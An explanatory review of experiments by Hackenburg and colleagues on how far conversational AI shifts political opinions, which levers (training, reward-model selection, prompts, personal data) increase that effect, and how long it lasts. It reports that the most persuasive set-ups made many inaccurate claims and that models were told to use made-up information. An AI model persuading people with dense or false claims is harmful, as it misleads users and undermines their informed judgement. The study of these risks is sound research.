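# How long AI political persuasion lasts and what limits it: the experiments of Hackenburg, Margetts and the UK AI Security Institute

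## The researchers, their first studies and how they measure persuasion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a political position and answer objections as they come up. Since 2024, a group of researchers in Britain and the United States has run large experiments to find out whether a conversation with an AI can change someone's opinion on a policy and how long the change lasts. They also want to know whether it affects what people do outside a survey, such as signing petitions, giving money and voting.

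Kobi Hackenburg is the lead author of each study. At the end of 2025 he was a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute and a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Helen Margetts, Professor of Society and the Internet at Oxford, co-wrote the first study with him, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), which tested whether an AI persuades better when it knows something about its reader.

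Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics (LSE) joined the next study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether bigger models persuade better. The same six authors had circulated an early version, partly funded by the AI Safety Institute, as *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). They thanked Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford psychologist, and Luke Hewitt, now in Stanford's sociology department, in the acknowledgements. Both men then joined Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues as co-authors on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, as did David Rand of MIT and Cornell. That study, published in *Science* in December 2025, moved from written messages to live conversation. A "lever" here is any feature of an AI or its use that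 an operator can change to make it more persuasive.

Two more studies came out in 2026. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted petition signatures and donations in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Margetts is an author of the second study but had no part in the first.

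| Study | Form of persuasion | People persuaded | Margetts | Tappin | Hewitt | Summerfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring, 2024 | one message | 8,587 (US) | yes | no | no | no |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, model size, 2025 | one message | 25,982 (US) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, levers, 2025 | mostly conversation | 42,357 (UK) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
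| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions, 2026 | conversation | 14,779 (UK) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders, 2026 | conversation | 6,923 (UK issues) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

News reports usually put the number of participants in the levers study at 76,977. That figure is the total for three experiments, and some people took part in more than one, so the number of distinct individuals is lower.

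### How the group measures a change of opinion

All three experiments in the levers study are survey experiments, a design that the later work mostly follows. UK adults answered questions online and were randomly assigned what they saw in between. They came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies.

A participant first passes a short writing test and reads a consent form, which mentions that a conversation with an AI may follow. The software then picks a political issue at random. The participant answers three questions about a statement on that issue, on a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 100 (full agreement), and explains the answer in a few words. The software then randomly assigns most participants to a text conversation with a language model, which is instructed to argue for a fixed position regardless of the participant's view. The conversation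 lasts two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the participant and one reply. Afterwards, the participant answers the same three questions again.

The researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group instead. Most of them also chat with an AI, but about dogs, office work or iPhones. The control group is needed because people don't always give the same answer twice, and a few minutes of being asked about politics might itself shift an answer. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a gap between them at the end must come from the persuasion or from luck, which large samples keep small. The persuasive effect is the average final opinion of the people the AI tried to persuade minus that of the control group. The researchers give it in percentage points (pp), one for each point on the scale. They also adjust for each person's opening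 answers, which makes the estimate more precise.

Suppose the control group ends at an average of 50 and the group that talked to a persuasive AI ends at 59. The persuasive effect is 59 − 50 = 9 pp. This is a difference between averages, not the share of people who switched sides. Everyone might have moved nine points, or half the group might have moved eighteen and the rest not at all. Someone who goes from 20 to 29 still opposes the policy, and someone who goes from 75 to 84 already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the people who switched separately in the expert study, where 48% of initial opponents who talked to an AI ended up as supporters.

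The figure of 9 measures agreement with one policy statement, minutes after a conversation about only that policy. It is not a number of votes, because people in an election choose between parties or candidates with views on many issues, and may not vote at all.

The choice of issues also affects the result, because average agreement can't rise much if most people already agree. For their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten statements from YouGov polls that had middling public support and were balanced between left and right. They later used 697 statements, some from YouGov's list of topics and some written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, after removing unclear or awkwardly phrased ones by hand. Averaging over hundreds of issues makes the result depend much less on which ones were chosen.

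Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being randomly assigned to a group, without giving a final opinion, and the rate varied between groups. Among those assigned to the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters, 10.6% dropped out, against 3.1% in the control group. If the people who quit were the ones least open to persuasion, the results would overstate the AI's effect. The researchers therefore reran every analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. The effect of GPT-4o in the first experiment fell from 8.4 to 8.2 percentage points, so dropouts can explain very little of it.

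The expert study uses the same scale and the same kind of control conversation, so its figures are fairly easy to compare with these. The petition study does not share this setup. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes there on seven-point scales, and an increase of one percentage point in petition signing means that one more person in a hundred signed.

### Does it help to know the reader?

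The work began with a fear dating from the 2016 US presidential election, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at individual voters, a practice known as microtargeting. A language model could in principle go further and write a new message for every reader. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns*, Hackenburg and Margetts give the example of a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree, who would get a very different text from a 61-year-old religious conservative man who left education after high school.

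To test this, Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 Americans on Prolific and asked each of them for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. A web application passed some of these facts to GPT-4, then the best publicly available model, which wrote an argument of about 200 words on the spot. The largest group read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes. Others read a message tailored to attributes they did not have, or a generic one written without any information about them. The control group read nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts did not ask participants for their views on the issue beforehand, so they estimated the effect by comparing the groups' final opinions, adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge.

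| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly | Generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

*Persuasive effects in percentage points against the control group.*

On average, the tailored messages did somewhat worse than the generic one, but a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.23). On China and NATO, the generic message did better by more than chance would easily explain. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't reliably help either, with each extra attribute adding 0.13 percentage points. The results on renewable energy are little help in judging tailoring, because support was so high at the start that no message changed anyone's view.

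Hackenburg and Margetts offer a few possible reasons why the personal data did not help. The same arguments for a policy may work best on nearly everyone. Or GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or relied on stereotypes, so that a message written for religious conservatives put off actual religious conservatives. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Better models might change the result if GPT-4 misjudged the groups, but not if the same arguments work best on nearly everyone. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Margetts said that the finding went "some way towards challenging" the grand claims that technology executives had made about microtargeting.

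By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that personalized messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than general ones. Their four studies had 1,788 participants in total, about a fifth of the Oxford sample, and covered consumer marketing as well as politics. They also fitted messages to personality and moral values, while Hackenburg and Margetts used the kind of data found in a voter file. Both results may be right, since the studies tested different things. When Hackenburg's group tested personalization again with much larger samples, they did find a gain, but of less than one point.

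### Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

Developers had made models better at many tasks mainly by making them larger. If larger models were also more persuasive, each new generation would be harder to resist. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2024 with 25,982 US adults. They took 22 open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and briefly trained them all in the same way to follow instructions. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, two of the leading commercial models at the time. Each model wrote three messages on each of ten US issues, 720 in all, and each participant in the AI group read one.

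A message from a model of average size had an effect of 5.77 pp. The effect rose by 1.26 pp for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count (a 2.7-fold increase in size), or about 2.9 pp for a tenfold increase. Returns diminish because going from 70 to 700 billion parameters adds only as much persuasive effect as going from 7 to 70 billion, but takes ten times as many new parameters. In direct comparisons, Claude-3-Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the messages that human researchers had written.

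The forecast for larger models depends on which curve is fitted to the results. The best-fitting curve flattens out, which implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 percentage point over one with 300 billion. Under a power law, the gain from further growth could reach 5 points, a difference that would matter a good deal in a close election. The forecast deserves less confidence than the pattern among the models tested, because the power law fitted only modestly worse and the group had not planned this comparison in advance.

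Basic task completion may explain much of that pattern. The researchers scored messages for whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side, and small models often failed. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the link between model size and persuasion shrank towards zero. Larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they followed the instructions, and the commercial models already had full scores, so they could not improve further on this measure. The evidence is indirect, because the scores were not assigned at random and could reflect some other quality that comes with size.

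### From messages to conversation

Hackenburg and his co-authors called for tests of dialogue at the end of both papers. A large model has little room in a 200-word text to use abilities that a small one lacks, and it cannot respond to an individual reader's doubts. Dialogue also looked promising because Rand, with other colleagues, had used conversations with an AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

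The levers study directly compared conversation with static messages. In its first experiment, some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which had an effect of 6.1 pp. Conversation with the same model had an effect 2.94 pp larger (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). In the third experiment, a message by the newer GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 pp, and conversation added 3.60 pp (2.55 to 4.65). Hackenburg and colleagues reported these gains as 41% and 52% of the static message's effect. The first percentage looks like an error, because 2.94 divided by 6.1 is 48%, so the figures in points are safer to use.

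The comparison shows which format persuades more in ordinary use, but not how much of the advantage comes from the back-and-forth. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people read 200 words in about one minute, so people who talked to the AI saw far more argument and also got replies to their own objections.

By contrast, in two US studies reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point to the smaller scale of that work, and a three-point gap is easy to miss without a large sample. In two tests with two different models, the gap was well above zero, which is good evidence that conversation has the larger immediate effect. A month later, though, its lead over the static message had almost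 disappeared.

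## Which features make a conversational AI more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues designed the levers study to find out what makes some AIs more persuasive than others in conversation. They ran its three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political issues. For each persuasive conversation, software randomly chose the model, the strategy in its instructions and whether the model received information about the participant. In the second and third experiments, the software also chose whether the model got extra training or other help to make it more persuasive. This random assignment let the researchers estimate how much each feature added to persuasion. All effects in this section were measured just after the conversation.

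### Model size

The researchers measured model size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's original training. They compared 17 models, and the largest used more than 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a persuasive effect 1.59 percentage points larger (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

That average covers two groups of models with different patterns. The researchers gave the ten open models identical post-training, which is training applied after a model has learned from its main body of text. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.83 pp. The other seven came with post-training that their developers had designed and mostly kept secret. In this group, the gain was only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there was no reliable trend. For instance,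 GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 were both less persuasive than a version of GPT-4o that had probably used much less compute.

Across all models, the predicted gain in persuasiveness is 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in compute, so a model with 100 times the compute of the current best would gain about 3.2 pp. The researchers also tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they assumed were the same size. The newer one was 3.5 pp more persuasive, so the change in post-training apparently had a larger effect than the one predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute.

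The margin is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 3.50 pp includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion method to both versions. Without that method, the effects were 11.76 and 8.62 pp, a gap of about 3.15 pp, almost the same as the prediction for size. The prediction also extrapolates beyond the largest model tested, and its interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.3 pp. OpenAI has not published the size of either version. Still, an update of a few months had an effect comparable to that predicted for a very large and expensive increase in scale, and the result for developers' models suggests that extra size might add even less than predicted.

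### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. This added 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

The other way used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the average persuasive effect of the two open models tested, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 pp from 7.3 pp.

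The smaller model gained the most. Its effect rose by 51%, from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford statement, Hackenburg said that "very small, widely-available models" can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. Anyone can download an 8-billion-parameter model and run it on a good laptop, where a company cannot enforce its safeguards. But the reward model was a specially trained version of GPT-4o, so the small model depended on a large proprietary one to choose its replies. The experiment does not show whether a small reward model would work as well.

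Developers' own models gained much less from the method, 0.63 pp on average. They gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 pp in the third. The researchers suggest these models write drafts so similar that the reward model's choice makes little difference. They also think their method understates what is possible, because every draft followed the same instructions. The reward model could pick the best story, for example, but could not replace storytelling with evidence.

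### Personal information

The levers study tested personalization in three ways. The simplest put the participant's opening score and written explanation into the model's instructions. In the second, the researchers trained models on dialogues that included this information and nine more facts, such as age, education and party. In the third, they gave all of this to the reward model so that it could pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

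Personalization made the AI more persuasive by an average of 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 8.5-point effect it had without personalization. No personalization method had an estimated gain as large as 1 point.

The early study of tailored messages left open whether the same arguments work best on nearly everyone or GPT-4 had wrongly predicted what would persuade each reader. The new result favours the first explanation. A reward model is trained on people's actual responses, so it need not rely on stereotypes about religious conservatives or young liberals, yet the personal data helped it very little.

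One objection is that a score, a few words of explanation and nine facts make a thin profile. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year may hold a record of their worries, work and past arguments, and they may have come to trust it. The comparison also covers only what the AI knew in advance. Without the profile, the AI could still respond to what the participant wrote, so both groups got some tailoring.

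This objection limits how widely the result applies. If people mostly respond to the same arguments, a longer record wouldn't help an AI much in choosing among them. None of these experiments tested the effect of trust. In their later study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

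Another study seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, which in some cases knew their demographic details. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. It raised the odds of higher agreement after the debate by 81.2%.

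This result compares an informed AI with human opponents, so it doesn't isolate the value of the information, which requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details. The original article also reported a significant difference in that comparison, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew the claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). With 12 conditions and an average of 75 people in each, the experiment could not distinguish a large benefit from none. The levers study is a better guide to what a short profile adds because it compared tens of thousands of conversations.

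### Instructions

An operator can change a model's instructions in seconds and at no cost. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. The basic set was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the others each added a strategy, mostly from research on political persuasion.

| Strategy in the instructions | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
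|---|---|---|---|
| Information: present facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate: techniques from UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the listener's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
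| Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views first | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

*Effects in percentage points, compared with the basic instruction.*

The information prompt raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 percentage points, an increase of 27%. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving no strategy, although human canvassers have changed attitudes with both. The researchers warn that the result applies to these strategies as an AI carries them out. People may not believe that a machine is really listening or shares their values. Deep canvassing also uses some of the turns in a short conversation for questions, which leaves fewer for argument.

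### Does the number of claims explain the differences?

The most persuasive strategies also tended to produce the most factual statements. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore proposed that information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, contributes much of an AI's persuasiveness. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated well (0.87) with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasive effect.

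The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so it is safe to conclude that the information prompt caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But they did not assign the number of claims separately. A model told to give evidence may also write more, sound more certain or stay closer to the topic, and any of these could explain the extra persuasion.

The researchers also compared every combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between these combinations, and 75% among developers' own models. These percentages describe differences between group averages, not changes in any one person's opinion.

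Some of the results fit the explanation poorly. In the third experiment, models that argued from norms made nearly three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction but persuaded slightly less, so what a claim is about evidently matters too. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation on the open models. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would predict a gain of about 0.35 pp, but the actual gain was 2.32 pp. Most of it must have come from something else, perhaps better choices among claims.

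Newer models may make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a more recent model averaged 2.01 claims per message, using a persuasion prompt and 60 issues from the levers study. The average across the levers study was 0.70. The newer model is the most likely reason for the difference, but the comparison was not controlled.

### A test against expert human persuaders

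If persuasion depends so much on the volume of information, an AI should have an advantage over any human who has to type. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between language models and humans, though results varied widely between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues later compared the two directly, between October 2025 and May 2026, using newer models with the information prompt and people who had good reason to be persuasive.

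Software matched each participant at random with an AI or a human for a text conversation about one of ten UK policies. Participants were not told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included the best of 1,154 laypeople from a four-round tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Other human persuaders were canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

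| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

*Effects and leads in percentage points.*

The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5). The AI was still 4.1 pp ahead in that experiment.

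Second, the researchers held some of the AIs to roughly human message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restricted AIs only tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Their conversations lasted as many turns as those of the unrestricted AI, so participants losing interest doesn't explain the drop in persuasiveness.

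This is stronger evidence than the comparison of instructions because the researchers directly changed how much the AI could write and how fast. It shows that the AI's lead over skilled humans depended on its output. But the limit reduced words, speed and claims together, so the result doesn't show that the claims themselves made the AI persuasive. Claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. This fits the idea that the AI became less persuasive because it conveyed less information.

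Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 matters about as much as going from 20 to 40. But the number of claims can't easily explain why the coached debaters tied with an AI that made about 12 per conversation. The debaters' count rose by 54%, or 1.6 claims, which implies that they made only between four and five. Good debaters seem to persuade more with each claim, and the unrestricted AI beat them by making many more claims.

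The chat software may have exaggerated the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by other AIs, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. Canvassers also normally talk to people aloud, which the study did not test.

### Accuracy

An AI that makes dozens of claims in a few minutes may get many of them wrong. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

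The share of accurate claims was lower for many of the most persuasive set-ups. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points. The information prompt lowered accuracy more, especially for the newer models.

| Model with the information prompt, third experiment | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Persuasive effect |
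|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 pp |

With other instructions, the share of these four models' claims that were accurate ranged from 73% to 90%. Grok-3 made the most claims and the least accurate ones but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5, so making more claims, or less accurate ones, does not guarantee that a model will be more persuasive.

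The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if an operator combined all the features that increase persuasion. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of features looked most persuasive, and measured an effect of 15.9 pp in those, compared with 9.4 pp on average. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, or roughly seven per person. (The preprint gave the share as 29.7%.) The effect is barely above that of GPT-4.5 with the information prompt, which suggests that a good model with one line of instructions already achieves most of the persuasion possible.

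The levers study provides some evidence against the idea that false claims make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (a difference of −0.73 pp, p = 0.16). This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. They also compared set-ups while adjusting for the total number of claims, and more false claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of the experiments.

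The expert study supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Because they seem to persuade about as well as true ones, an operator who only wants to persuade has little reason to remove them.

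Nothing in the results suggests that a persuasive AI has to be inaccurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models on successful dialogues raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and did not make them more or less persuasive.

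## How much of the opinion change remains after weeks and months

The effects reported so far come from questions people answered minutes after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in two studies the same questions again, one month later in the levers study and five to ten months later in the expert study.

The retained share is the persuasive effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect among the same people. If a conversation raises agreement by 10 percentage points and 4 of those points remain a month later, the retained share is 40%. The control group also answers the follow-up survey, so news that moves everyone's opinion in the meantime cancels out.

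The calculation has to use the same people both times because some participants never answer the second survey, and those who do may be easier or harder to persuade than the rest. In the levers study, the immediate effect of GPT-4o's first conversation was 8.4 pp among everyone but 8.8 pp among those who came back. Dividing by the figure for everyone would have given a retained share of 38% instead of 36%. This error is small, but it would be larger if the people who returned differed more from the rest.

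Researchers often call a lasting effect "durable", which can mean that it is still detectable, mostly intact, or large enough to matter. With a big enough survey, they can detect an effect that has nearly vanished, and an effect that hasn't shrunk at all can still be too small to matter.

### After one month

The levers study followed up only on its first experiment, and only on conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each participant in that experiment had two conversations, the first about one of ten issues and the second about an issue from a much larger set. The published degrees of freedom imply that the analysis included about 7,000 people for the first conversation and 19,000 for the second, or roughly two-thirds of those who could have returned. The first number is lower because many participants had talked to other models in that conversation.

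| Persuader | Time of follow-up | Immediate effect | Later effect (95% interval) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first conversation | 1 month | 8.80 | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| GPT-4o, second conversation | 1 month | 8.99 | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| GPT-4o, static message | 1 month | 6.05 | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |
| AI in the expert study | median 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
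| Humans in the expert study | median 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

*Effects in percentage points, among people who answered both surveys.*

Around 60% of the immediate effect had gone within a month. The rest was still detectable, with both intervals for conversation well above zero, and in that sense Hackenburg and colleagues are right to describe the changes in attitudes as durable.

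The static message had a smaller initial effect than conversation but kept a larger share of it. Conversation began 2.94 pp ahead, but its lead was only about 0.1 pp by the follow-up. This 2.84 pp drop was statistically significant (interval 0.47 to 5.21). Most of conversation's added effect seems to have faded. The estimate for the message is imprecise, though, so conversation may still have had a modest advantage after a month.

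Two steps after the conversation may have affected how much of the opinion change lasted. First, the software showed participants their scores from before and after, and asked them to explain any difference in writing. Giving reasons for a new opinion might make it last longer. The researchers then told participants that the AI had been designed to persuade them and encouraged anyone whose view had changed to reflect on why, which might have led some to change back. Someone persuaded by a chatbot in ordinary life would usually get neither the writing exercise nor the warning. The study did not measure the effect of either.

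### After five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited two groups from the expert study to take a new survey: everyone whom an AI or a human had tried to persuade, and the control group. In the three experiments about political opinions, 2,782 of the original 4,055 people (69%) again rated their agreement on each issue they had discussed. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier (median ten).

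The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but its lead had shrunk by almost three-quarters, from 5.6 pp right after the conversation to 1.5 pp (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4).

The evidence that the AI's lasting effect was larger than the humans' is stronger than the evidence on how much of the AI's effect remained. The control group was relatively small, so comparisons with it are less precise. The interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 pp, or about 3% to 26% of the immediate effect. The humans may also have had a small lasting effect, because their interval reaches 1.9 pp, the same as the AI's estimate.

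The retained shares of 14% and 5% are therefore too uncertain to show that opinions changed by an AI last longer than opinions changed by a person. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the retained share was at least as large for the AI as for the humans. They had some reason to expect a smaller share for the AI, because its long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments, and earlier psychological research suggests that opinions formed with less scrutiny fade sooner. There was no sign of this faster fading in the follow-up.

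The researchers also checked whether the effect on donations had lasted. About four and a half months later, they gave people who had talked to an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children a new £1 bonus and let them choose how much of it to give to the charity. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pp of the bonus immediately after the conversation to 1.4 pp, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. Even the top of that interval is about a third of the original lead.

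This was a harder test than repeating an opinion question, because participants had to give up money a second time. Some may have felt they had already done their part. Their first donation went to the charity whatever they decided later.

### How quickly the effect fades

Together, the two follow-ups suggest that the loss slows over time. About 14% of the AI's effect remained at a median of ten months. If the effect had shrunk every month to 36% or even 42% of its size the month before, less than 0.02% would have been left after ten months, which is too little for a survey to detect.

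The one-month and ten-month results fit together better if people lose much of the change quickly and the rest slowly than if they lose it at a constant rate. For example, if 40% of the effect is left after one month and 14% after ten, about 89% of the remaining effect survives each month in between. At a constant rate, about 82% would have to survive each month to leave 14% after ten months. That would leave 82% after the first month, about twice what the levers study found.

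The uncertainty about the later effect barely changes this. Even if the true remaining effect were only 0.4 percentage points, the bottom of the interval, it would be 3% of the immediate effect, still far more than would remain at a constant rate of 36% or 42%.

A more serious problem is that the calculation combines two different studies. The levers follow-up tested one older model using eight sets of instructions. The expert study used newer models that all relied on facts and evidence, had longer conversations, and covered ten issues that debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. The opinion change may have faded more slowly in the expert study from the start, so there may have been no steep early drop. To settle this, researchers would have to survey the same people several times, such as after a week, a month and six months.

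The averages also don't show whether nearly everyone kept a slight change of opinion or a few people kept a large one.

### Could something else explain the lasting effect?

Almost a third of the participants in the expert study did not return, which would inflate the later effect if most of them had resisted the AI. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human. The AI's lead over humans also remained when the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who dropped out, and when they calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the result. These checks support that lead more directly than they support the 1.9 pp effect against the control group.

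Participants in the expert study had about four conversations on average, mostly on different issues, but some discussed the same issue again in a later experiment. Someone in the control group of one experiment might then have heard the case for the same policy in the next, which would tend to make a lasting effect look smaller than it was.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up by publishing a plan before they collected the data. Preregistration stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. Its absence matters more when an effect is only just distinguishable from zero, as the AI's remaining effect is. However, the researchers reused the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments and changed only the outcome variable, which left them less room to choose among analyses.

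Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted without changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain effects lasting for months. A participant would have to remember what the AI had argued for and still want to please the researchers most of a year later. Some evidence from other research also suggests that such behaviour is uncommon. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) cites research in which telling participants the purpose of an experiment barely changed the results, and paying them to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently work either.

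The argument is convincing for the part of the effect that lasted. It is weaker for the part that disappeared, since a wish to please the researchers would also fade after the session. The follow-up can't show whether the 11 points that disappeared were a real change of opinion that later wore off or partly a passing reaction to the survey. However, a wish to please is a poor explanation for the AI's lead over humans, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human.

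### What other follow-ups have found

In the best-known study of lasting persuasion by AI, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. It therefore meets the stricter standard of remaining mostly intact, which the political effects in the levers study did not meet after one month.

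The subject may explain the difference. A conspiracy theory makes claims about what happened, and a person who learns of strong evidence against one may have no reason to believe it again. A view on taxes or immigration also depends on values and on arguments from both sides, and people keep hearing the other side after the conversation ends. The studies also differed in their participants, models and questions, which could also explain the difference.

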